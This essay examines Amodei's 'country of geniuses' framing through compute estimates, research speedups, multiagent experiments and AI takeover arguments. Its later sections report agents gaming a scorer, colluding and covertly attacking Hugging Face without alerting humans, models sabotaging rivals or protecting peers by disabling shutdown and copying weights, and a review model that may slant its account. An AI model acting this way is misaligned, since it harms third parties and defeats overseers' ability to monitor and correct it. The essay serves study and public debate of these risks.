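The arguments about science, jobs and misuse don't need the word "country", and the argument about ownership is better without it. Comparing AI to a country matters most in the case for treating AI as a hostile state. It also helps convey scale, since few people have any idea what a workforce of 50 million experts could do.

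### A description from the seller

Kate Aronoff bluntly criticized Amodei's motives in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* (The New Republic, June 2026). She wrote that he acts as if he has special knowledge about how to regulate his company, when he is really a chief executive like any other and wants to write his own rules. Anthropic was then nearing a $1 trillion valuation, and it was worth more than $2 trillion by the time its shares began trading in November. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) calculated that its founders had an average of $26.7 billion on paper and called the company's story one of "hubris presenting itself as morality".

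The image can help to sell AI even when Amodei uses it as a warning. If a product might rival a nation, investors will want a share of it and governments will want to talk to the company that makes it. Other AI companies have the same incentive to describe their products as this powerful. The mathematician writing for ACS suggested that OpenAI's proofs might persuade people that the company was close to human-level AI, which would help it before its own planned stock market launch.

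UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence*, a review of Amodei's January 2026 essay, criticizes him for treating the commercial race as a force of nature instead of a choice made by leaders like himself. The image makes this easier because nobody in his thought experiment asks the people who built the datacenter whether they should have built it.

Amodei anticipated some of this in 2024, when he wrote that it is "bad for your soul" to spend too much time "talking your book", a financial term for promoting your own investments. He also thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world by themselves. These are good standards, and his critics can fairly hold him to them. A video telling investors that AI will make cancer a relic of the past does not seem to meet them.

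Amodei's conduct doesn't settle whether he is sincere, because an admirer and a cynic could each explain it. Anthropic risked a $200 million Pentagon contract by refusing to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government declared the company a supply chain risk. The dispute also moved Claude to the top of the app rankings. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the rest would still leave them extremely rich.

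Neither explanation would show whether the image is accurate. Amodei's motive is a good reason to give less weight to claims that rest on his word alone, such as Anthropic's private measurements of its own models, but a much weaker reason to dismiss an argument that anyone can examine. Tegmark and Yudkowsky, who want companies to stop building such systems, expect AI to be even more powerful than Amodei does. The sceptics have interests too, since Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding *AI as Normal Technology* into a book.

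Readers can look for evidence they could check without trusting the company. Anyone with enough expertise can run OpenAI's published Lean proofs and compare them with the original problems. OpenAI also says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has shown it only to a committee of five physicists. Until others can read it, they have little reason to count it as evidence of genius.

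## How much work millions of fast copies could do

Even if the sceptics are wrong and companies do build geniuses, the effect on the world would depend on how many copies the hardware can run and how much of the world's work consists of thinking. Amodei says that his "millions" of copies match the size he expects training clusters (large groups of linked chips) to reach by about 2027.

### From a training run to a population

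Language models read and write text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. To produce one token, a computer does about two operations for each weight in the model, multiplying by the weight and adding the result to a running total. To learn from one token, it does about six. Two of these make a prediction, and the other four work out how each weight should change to improve it. A cluster can therefore generate roughly three tokens in the time it takes to learn from one.

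Suppose a company trains a model with N weights on D tokens in T seconds:

1. Training takes 6ND operations, so the cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second.
2. Generating one token takes 2N operations.
3. If the cluster is as efficient at generating as at training, it produces (6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens a second.

If the model learns from 30 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the cluster can generate about 10 million tokens a second. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or a little over eight tokens a second. The cluster could therefore run a million copies at ten tokens a second each, roughly the speed of human thought, or 100,000 copies at ten times that speed.

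If a company uses extra chips to train a bigger model on the same text in the same time, it can run cleverer copies on its training chips, but no more of them. This is because adding weights increases the computation needed for training and for running each copy in the same proportion. To run more copies, the company has to train on more tokens, add chips that it didn't use for training, or find a way to run the model with less computation.

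### Why real clusters differ

Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. During training, the chips process huge numbers of tokens at once and spend most of their time calculating. When a model writes, it has to finish each token before it starts the next, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory every time. Companies run hundreds of sessions together so that each fetch of the weights serves all of them, but the chips also have to fetch each session's context, the record of what that copy has read and written so far.

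Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could run on all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in the world at the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. With requests of 8,000 tokens, they could in theory generate 36 billion tokens a second, or 20 billion after Epoch AI adjusted its calculations to fit real tests. That figure fell to 6 billion with requests of 25,000 tokens, which are typical for coding agents, and to 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens. A genius working on one project for weeks would have a lot to remember, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

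Models may also need more tokens than people do to complete the same work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has given them software tasks that take human programmers a known amount of time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, whereas a person thinks through about 30,000 tokens an hour. On this basis, a cluster that generates 10 million tokens a second would do the work of 36,000 to 360,000 people, rather than a million.

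Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and its successes shape its weights, can lead to an error in the other direction. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the stages after the initial reading will take at least 90% of training computation in 2027. Anyone who counts only the text the model read, but divides by the length of the whole training period, will therefore get far too few copies.

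### What others have estimated

In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky bases his estimate of several hundred million copies on the assumptions that training takes 10^30 operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work. The example cluster would supply fewer than 300,000 years of work if it ran copies for as long as it spent training the model.

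The results differ about a thousandfold largely because Karnofsky imagined a much larger training run, in about 2036. AI 2027 projected that the largest runs would reach only 2 × 10^28 operations by early 2027. If each copy needed as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, that many operations would run about six million copies for a year, which fits Amodei's "millions".

Epoch AI started from a real company's hardware instead. It estimated that around September 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running models, and that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks through 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, those tokens match the output of 80 million people. If OpenAI's model needs as many tokens per hour of work as it did on METR's tasks, the figure falls to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central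 estimate of 7 million, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 400,000 and about 300 million. A third method, which divides the hardware's computing power by that of a human brain, gives about 100,000.

The estimated number of workers for the same company and the same chips can vary by a factor of several hundred, depending on what counts as a worker. Epoch AI also stresses that its estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 can do, so these workers could not have replaced seven million employees.

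AI 2027 describes fewer but much faster copies. Its leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, runs 300,000 AI researchers in early 2027, each at about 20 times the speed of human thought. They use only 6% of the company's computing power, so all of it would run about five million copies at that speed.

### Millions or fifty million

Amodei's January 2026 essay gives several different figures for the number and speed of the copies. His definition describes millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. A few paragraphs later, his imaginary country has 50 million people. He attributes its advantage to AI's ability to operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but then assumes only ten cognitive actions for every one a human takes. Fortune repeated both the "millions" and the 50 million.

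The table shows what some combinations of speed and number of copies would require. Human speed is set at ten tokens a second, 300 times that speed is an example of "hundreds", and one million copies is the low end of "millions".

| Copies and speed | Equivalent number at human speed | Tokens a second | Example clusters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million at 10 times | 10 million | 100 million | About 10 |
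| 1 million at 100 times | 100 million | 1 billion | About 100 |
| 50 million at 10 times | 500 million | 5 billion | About 480 |
| 50 million at 100 times | 5 billion | 50 billion | About 4,800 |
| 50 million at 300 times | 15 billion | 150 billion | About 14,400 |

The largest version would do 1,500 times as much thinking as the smallest. It would have three times as many workers as there are working-age people in the world, while the smallest would have about as many workers as a medium-sized country.

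Fifty million copies at ten times human speed would need 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 imply that this is a quarter of what the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce at the end of 2025 with short requests, but ten times what they could produce with the longest requests. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of a given size to grow 3.4-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about two years. The copies would then use all of that capacity, leaving none for existing customers, whose demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year. The best American models would probably need even more capacity, because Epoch AI thinks they are considerably larger than Kimi K2.6.

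An estimate of 50 million copies looks too high for 2027, but "millions" looks possible. A reader in the forum thread *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* similarly argued that if powerful AI arrives soon, companies will have the hardware for only "millions or at best tens of millions" of copies.

The speed figures depend on whether people compare the AI with human thinking or typing. In spring 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models wrote 30 to 60 tokens a second, which is three to six times as fast as a person thinks. The same models were roughly 35 to 70 times as fast as someone typing 40 words a minute (less than one token a second), which is well within Amodei's range. The comparison with thinking is fairer for research, since scientists spend far more time thinking than typing.

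Even the smallest of these populations would be enormous by the standards of AI research. The forum post *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind current progress. A company with 100,000 equally good copies would have more researchers than the whole field, but it would still have to wait for everything that thinking can't speed up.

### When only the thinking gets faster

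Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and AI does that part s times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. At a hundred times human speed, the thinking takes about a month, but the experiments still take a year. The project therefore takes a little over 13 months, which is only about nine times faster. If five of the ten years were spent waiting, the project would be only about twice as fast.

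| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 300 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

Whether the geniuses think a hundred times or hundreds of times faster than people therefore matters little for most laboratory work, but it matters a great deal in pure mathematics, where thinking takes almost all the time.

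Amodei's tenfold speedup in biology looks ambitious by this measure. If AI thinks a hundred times faster than humans, a project becomes ten times faster only if thinking took up about 91% of the original time, and few biologists spend as little as 9% of their time on experiments. But the formula assumes the AI would do the same project in the same way. Better researchers might need fewer experiments or run many projects at once, and Amodei expects both. His forecast therefore depends much more on whether AI can reduce the time spent waiting for experiments than on how fast it thinks.

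### More researchers on the same problem

Each additional copy also helps less than the one before. Several teams may try the same idea, the best ideas get used up, and some steps can't begin until others are finished. If, for illustration, the speed of progress grew with the square root of the number of researchers, replacing 10,000 researchers with 50 million equally good ones, a 5,000-fold increase, would make a field move about 70 times as fast. Nobody knows the true relationship for AI geniuses, but a 5,000-fold speedup would be surprising.

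In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argued that limits of this kind could delay runaway progress even after AI takes over research and development. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his report.

Faster copies avoid part of the problem, since one fast researcher can do one step after another without duplicating anyone's work. But running copies much faster reduces the chips' total output. AI 2027 calculated that 1,000 of the specialised chips it imagined for 2027 could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy in the second case is 30 times faster, but together they produce only about 7% as many tokens. The simple exchange in the example cluster, a tenth of the copies at ten times the speed, therefore overstates total output at very high speeds.

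AI research has a further bottleneck because its experiments need the same kind of chips as the AI researchers themselves. OpenBrain, the fictional company in AI 2027, therefore gives only 6% of its computing power to its AI staff. AI 2027 expected that a larger share would produce too many researchers and leave too few chips to test their ideas, and it had the share of computing power for experiments rise from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027. A company with enough hardware to run millions of geniuses might sensibly run far fewer.

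### What has sped up so far

Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. That is about three times Epoch AI's rough count of everyone working at the leading AI companies, though far short of millions.

Anthropic also rates how much of its research and development AI does, on a scale from AL0 (none) to AL5 (everything, with no human involved). At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did 26% of the work at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, it at least did large pieces under close direction, but it did none of the work at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that the company based the ratings on internal records such as Slack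 messages, so outsiders can't easily check them.

A high rating means that AI does much of the work, but not necessarily that the company makes faster progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In February, Amodei had told Patel that coding models sped up the company's progress by perhaps 15 to 20% overall, up from 5% six months earlier.

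Amdahl's law shows how a fourfold gain for individuals could fit with a 20% gain for the company. If AI makes some tasks four times faster and the work as a whole goes 20% faster, those tasks were only about 22% of the original work. This is only a rough calculation, because the two estimates came from different people in different months. But Anthropic says it has run into the same law, with code now arriving faster than people can review it and staff coming up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

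AI can take over some of the reviewing too. Anthropic found that an automated check by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot service, which is useful but leaves most of the bugs for others to find.

The best results come from tasks with a clear goal. In one test, Claude speeds up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, it made the program about three times as fast, and by April 2026 about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, Claude agents working in parallel studied how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible score, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. However, people chose the problem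 and the scoring for the agents, and the method didn't work as well on full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to speed up. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude for a better next step. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore save researchers from many mistakes, but at other times its advice would be worse than their own choice.

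OpenAI has had a similar experience. In September it warned that "the overall pace of progress likely won't keep pace" with its measures of how much its agents do, according to the investor Tunguz. People had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Patel doubted that the gains were real. He asked Amodei where the "renaissance of software" was, since people were starting many projects with AI but he saw few new features that wouldn't otherwise exist. He also cited a study from the previous year in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them more productive, when it had made them about 20% less productive. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous. He said commercial pressure left the company no time to feel productive without being productive, and that it could see the results in its new models every few months.

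That is reasonable evidence that AI helps Anthropic, but the company can't rerun the year without AI to find out how much. The amount of code produced isn't enough to measure this either, because it can grow much faster than software improves. Programmers worldwide saved about a billion changes to the code-sharing site GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were on course for about 14 billion a year.

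### Whether the gains feed on themselves

If AI speeds up AI research, the better models that result should speed it up again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this loop with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. In the model, whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop.

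Suppose, as a simplification, that a 10% improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 8% improvement. The next rounds add 6.4% and then about 5%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If the first 10% led to 12% instead, each round would be bigger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but that they seem to be getting stronger. They also point out that AI might get better at the benchmarks used in AI research without getting equally better at other valuable work.

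This partly supports Amodei's 2024 view that self-improvement would matter less than people imagine. But in his January 2026 essay, he thought AI might be only a year or two from building its successor by itself. He told Patel that he expected the speedup to snowball from 10 or 20% to 25% and then 40%, as Anthropic removed the remaining obstacles to AI developing AI on its own.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence is too poor to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that almost all of this evidence comes from what companies choose to release. It warns that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

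### Fast, but not instant

How much work the copies did would also depend on how quickly people and companies adopted them. When Patel asked why AI hadn't had a larger effect on the economy, Amodei said that the technology and its adoption were both growing exponentially, with adoption some way behind. He expected change to be "extremely fast, but not instant". Individual programmers can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, at once. A large company has to get approval from its lawyers, check security, persuade managers to spend perhaps $50 million and then introduce the tool to 3,000 developers. Amodei thought that even a country of geniuses would not be an "infinitely compelling product".

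Patel called this explanation "cope", meaning an excuse for things the models can't do. Companies already hire people all the time, spending more than $50 trillion a year on wages. AI should be easier to hire, because it can read all of a company's messages in minutes, and an employer who has vetted one copy can hire as many more as it likes. If firms still prefer people, he reasoned, the models must lack something important, which he thought was the ability to learn on the job. His human video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like, but he can't teach a model in the same way.

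Amodei said that the country of geniuses clearly didn't exist yet, and that everyone in Washington would know if it did. He thought a model might make up for much of its inability to learn on the job by reading a million tokens about the job before it started, which would take a person days or weeks. He also saw a good chance that developers would solve the problem within a year or two.

Amodei and Patel both have a point, because they are mostly explaining different delays. Legal checks can explain why one company adopts the same tool months after another, but not why Patel, who needs nobody's approval, still pays people for tasks that involve only reading and writing text. A system that met Amodei's definition would remove the second delay, though a drug company would still need factories and a regulator's approval. Amodei's own example of slow adoption was the polio vaccine, which has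 existed for more than half a century without eliminating the disease.

Amodei's uncertainty about adoption also affects how many copies there will be. Datacenters take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order them long before it knows what it will earn. Its revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Amodei could in theory order computing power to match. But if he did so and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore planned for hundreds of billions of dollars rather than trillions, even though he thought the geniuses might arrive within a year or two.

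## Whether the copies would act together

Adding up the work of millions of copies treats them as one workforce. The word "country" goes further and suggests a single actor with its own will. Acting as one could mean any of three things. The copies could divide up a task that someone gives them, as Amodei's definition says they could. They could also act alike without ever being in contact, because they run on the same weights and so tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In the strongest sense, they could share a goal that nobody gave them and keep pursuing it when their instructions call for something else.

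The copies could deliver the benefits through teamwork alone. In a group developing a malaria vaccine, for example, each copy has to do its part and pass on its results, whatever else it wants. A dictator who used the copies to seize power would also need only their teamwork, because the dictator would supply the aim. But a takeover by the AIs themselves would require the copies to share a goal of their own. A single rebellious copy would face opposition from the other copies as well as from humans. And since the copies would probably have to prepare in secret, a great many of them would have to join in or at least keep quiet.

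The copies' similarity could lead them to act together, depending on what they have in common. If training left every copy convinced that AI should run the world, they would all want the same outcome without having to negotiate. But if it left every copy determined to finish its own task, copies with conflicting tasks would oppose each other, like two equally ambitious people who want the same job.

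### Working in teams

Copies of a model can already divide a large job among themselves. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. With little supervision, they produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for about $20,000. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that teams of agents bring large gains only when a task splits into parts that need little shared information, though it suggests that most economically relevant tasks do.

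Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares agents working as a team with agents working separately. Forty-five agents running Claude Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and compared notes on a shared forum. They found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens. Agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million tokens, so the team found about three times as many per token. However, roughly half of the team's flaws were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search, and on the remaining code the two methods did about equally well. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, which is a good reason to use both methods.

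The agents did worse when each one's work depended on the others'. Anthropic gave teams of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, and every game was bad. Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes that often clashed, and then abandoned them. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared files and also got most of their changes into the finished game. Assigning roles, or appointing one agent as chief executive, made little difference.

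Another test divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts all four shared favoured the wrong choice, and the right one depended on facts that only individual agents had. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Amodei's forecast for science assumes that what one copy discovers will reach the copies that need it, and only Mythos 5, the strongest model in this test, came close to that.

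### The same mistake many times over

The copies first showed their likeness in trivial ways. When 30 agents started work on the game at once, 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

The agents ran into more trouble when they had to share something scarce. Anthropic had them submit jobs to a system that could handle only a limited number, and gave them no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Agents also played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player scores higher by betraying the other, but both score lower if both betray than if both cooperate. They all adopted the same strategy and betrayed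 one another at the same moment, which ruined everyone's score.

These are small examples of correlated failure, in which one fault appears in many copies at once. People also make bad decisions, but usually different ones, so someone is left to repair the damage. If a million copies managed hospitals, power grids and company accounts, a fault that appeared only in a rare situation could affect every copy at once when that situation arose, even if none of them had a harmful goal.

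Similarity can also make it easier for copies to collude. In a pricing game, three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began fixing prices almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Nobody had suggested collusion, but it served each agent's existing goal of making a profit. The result is therefore evidence of how easily copies find an arrangement that suits each of them, not evidence that they work towards a shared goal.

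### When copies fight

Copies with identical weights may still work against each other. Anthropic put three copies of the same model to work on one program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. They soon took one another for saboteurs, and began locking each other out and writing software that repeatedly shut down the others' work. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the fights ended by force or never ended.

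*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reports that 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, although sometimes one copy had locked the others out first. In several runs, the copies held a contest to find the best-performing version of the program. The copy working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour it, and the losers gave way gracefully. Someone who shared the study in a forum thread of the same name couldn't tell whether this ability to cooperate had emerged by itself or came from Anthropic's training.

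A truce is a much better outcome than copies sabotaging each other, and in many of the peaceful runs the copies asked for a human to step in. But when the losers of the contest conceded, they dropped their own users' instructions because of a deal among AIs. The copies' skill at settling their differences is therefore a risk as well as a benefit if people are counting on conflicting orders to keep them divided.

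### AIs as checks on one another

People keep one another in check partly because nobody is strong enough to defeat everyone else. Some people hope that many AI systems would do the same, so that if one turned against humans, the others would notice and help to stop it. Amodei gave several reasons to doubt this in his January 2026 essay.

He pointed out that people vary enormously, whereas AI companies train their models in broadly similar ways, so the methods could fail everywhere at once. Suppose a monitor misses one dangerous act in ten. If ten monitors err independently, all of them will miss the same act only once in ten billion times. If they are copies with the same blind spot, they will all miss it one time in ten, however many copies there are.

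Using models from different companies should make their mistakes more independent, but Amodei thought there might be little real variety. Training is so expensive that all AI systems may eventually derive from a very small number of base models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular uses.

He also argued that a small misaligned share of the copies could be enough if they used technologies that favour attack. In his imaginary country of 50 million, one copy in a thousand would be 50,000 geniuses. If they tried to release a disease, the defenders would have to stop every attempt, because the attackers would need to succeed only once. He added that the balance of power among humans has sometimes nearly failed as well.

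These replies cover opposite cases. If the copies are alike, a fault in one is probably also in the copies guarding it. If they differ, most may be sound, but a minority could still do terrible damage. The second case is a stronger argument for a risk of destruction than for a risk of takeover, because releasing a disease wouldn't give the attackers control of the world, and the remaining 49,950,000 geniuses would be working against them.

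Copies in everyday use might not act together, because they would not all be in the same situation. One might negotiate for a hospital and another for its insurer, while others worked for rival companies or opposing armies, with instructions to distrust outsiders. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude. Competing firms would also have a strong interest in exposing faults in each other's models.

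An AI must be able to recognise deception to act as a check on other AIs. Anthropic tested this by having a model make 10 to 15 decisions based on reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The model wasn't warned that a source might be unreliable, but it could find the false reports by comparing the sources. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. More capable models may therefore be better at checking other AIs, provided they are willing to report what they find.

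That willingness is doubtful. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave tasks to eight models from six companies and let them learn about another model they had worked with before. According to a replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, the models learned about this partner from a company file, from the file and their instructions together, or from a summary of their own memories. Nobody told them to protect the partner, but all eight sometimes did, by putting deliberate errors in their answers, disabling a shutdown mechanism, pretending to obey, or trying to copy weights elsewhere. They protected even partners they recognised as uncooperative, and cooperative ones more often, with rates of up to 99%.

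This is the closest that laboratory work has come to showing a common cause among models, since they acted on an aim that was not in their instructions. It also supports Amodei's point about shared training, because models from competing companies behaved the same way. But the reason is unclear. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that it might be a general reluctance to harm other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The first would be much less worrying, because a model that dislikes harming others might protect people too. Earlier experiments, in which models changed their grades to spare a transcript's author from punishment, fit the first explanation better. Under either explanation, a model that lies to protect another model is a poor choice to supervise it.

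### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents began working together without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave messages for each other. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the company Wolf co-founded, which hosts AI models and data.

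Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete by the required method, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had used a forbidden method. They hoped data held by Hugging Face would help them understand and fool the scorer.

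OpenAI had not set up any such check, and METR thinks the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the answers they already had. Because of a wrong conclusion they had drawn from a paper about the test, hundreds of agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist. Their similarity probably contributed, since about 95% of them were copies of a single OpenAI research model, but they also passed the belief on to one another.

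METR used AI to label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
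| Because another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the 100 agents, and solutions or earlier records were the main reason for about 30.

The group organised itself surprisingly well. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited helpers. They developed rules for who could change shared files and who could veto a plan. Agents often followed these rules sensibly, but coordination sometimes broke down, and one agent reacted with alarm when it found that another had changed its files. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages so that others could verify the sender.

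Some agents also risked their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One wrote in its reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Several had less to lose because they had already concluded that they were likely to fail, but others pressed them to volunteer. METR saw no sign of agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

### Nobody told a human

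The agents did little to restrain one another. Many noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face went beyond their task, and most of those carried on. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulation of a real person. But when METR used AI to search the records of about 1,300 agents, it found only three to six that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did. Some had decided that reporting wasn't their job, or saw no obvious way to do it. This counts heavily against the hope that copies would inform on each other, although we can infer little from it about how a rival company's models would have behaved.

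The investigation ran into the same difficulty. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that made up the other 5% of the agents. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, its account didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, partly because the other agents had approved it. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule it out.

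OpenAI also limited the investigation. It agreed on the questions in advance, set the dates, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals didn't affect its conclusions except where noted. A commenter in the forum thread *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that official accident investigators get.

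### A common cause, or only a common test

The incident shows that copies can coordinate on a large scale without a human plan, and against rules they understand. It is much weaker evidence that they share a lasting aim. Nearly all of the recruits studied wanted to get past a scorer, a goal that came from the test OpenAI had given them. They often reasoned about evading automatic checks but rarely about hiding from people. Activity fell sharply once many of the agents stopped running on 12 July. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, so their helpfulness may have been less spontaneous than it looked. The investigation did not cover whether they would have been willing to do something worse.

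However, a shared project could continue after the copies working on it have ended, if each copy leaves instructions for the next. One agent passed its notes to a newly started copy that had the same task and far more time, and that copy became the group's main organiser. Another group of agents found the messages after 13 July and began signing them too.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating people knew of six months earlier. She thought that within another six months, agents could probably keep copies running secretly inside an AI company. They might then draw newer models into the group, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its work. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying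 very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful for that.

The commenter's explanation fits most of the motives in the table. It fits less well with the agents that gave up their own chances to help the rest, unless training to collaborate explains their behavior. Cotra admits that these agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. Her scenario also requires them to keep serving the group after the test ends, and the July records contain no clear case of that. The evidence for her scenario would be far stronger if copies with different tasks and owners protected one another for weeks with no score at stake.

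## Whether a lead in AI would become lasting dominance

If the copies did obey their owner, the first country to have them would gain an enormous workforce. But other countries would be building their own, and several of them have nuclear weapons. A lead large enough to dominate all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the policy researcher Govind Pimpale, defines the term as the ability to disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

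The argument that democracies should have powerful AI first, which Amodei makes in his entente strategy, depends on two claims about their lead. The lead must grow, or at least last long enough to use, and it must give them power over countries that refuse to cooperate. The first claim could be true without the second, because a country might stay ahead for decades and still be unable to defeat an enemy with nuclear weapons.

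### How a lead could run away

Amodei fears that the leader could gain a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI can help to design and train the next. But AI also speeds up followers' research. The lead grows only if the leader gains more speed from being ahead than followers gain from catching up.

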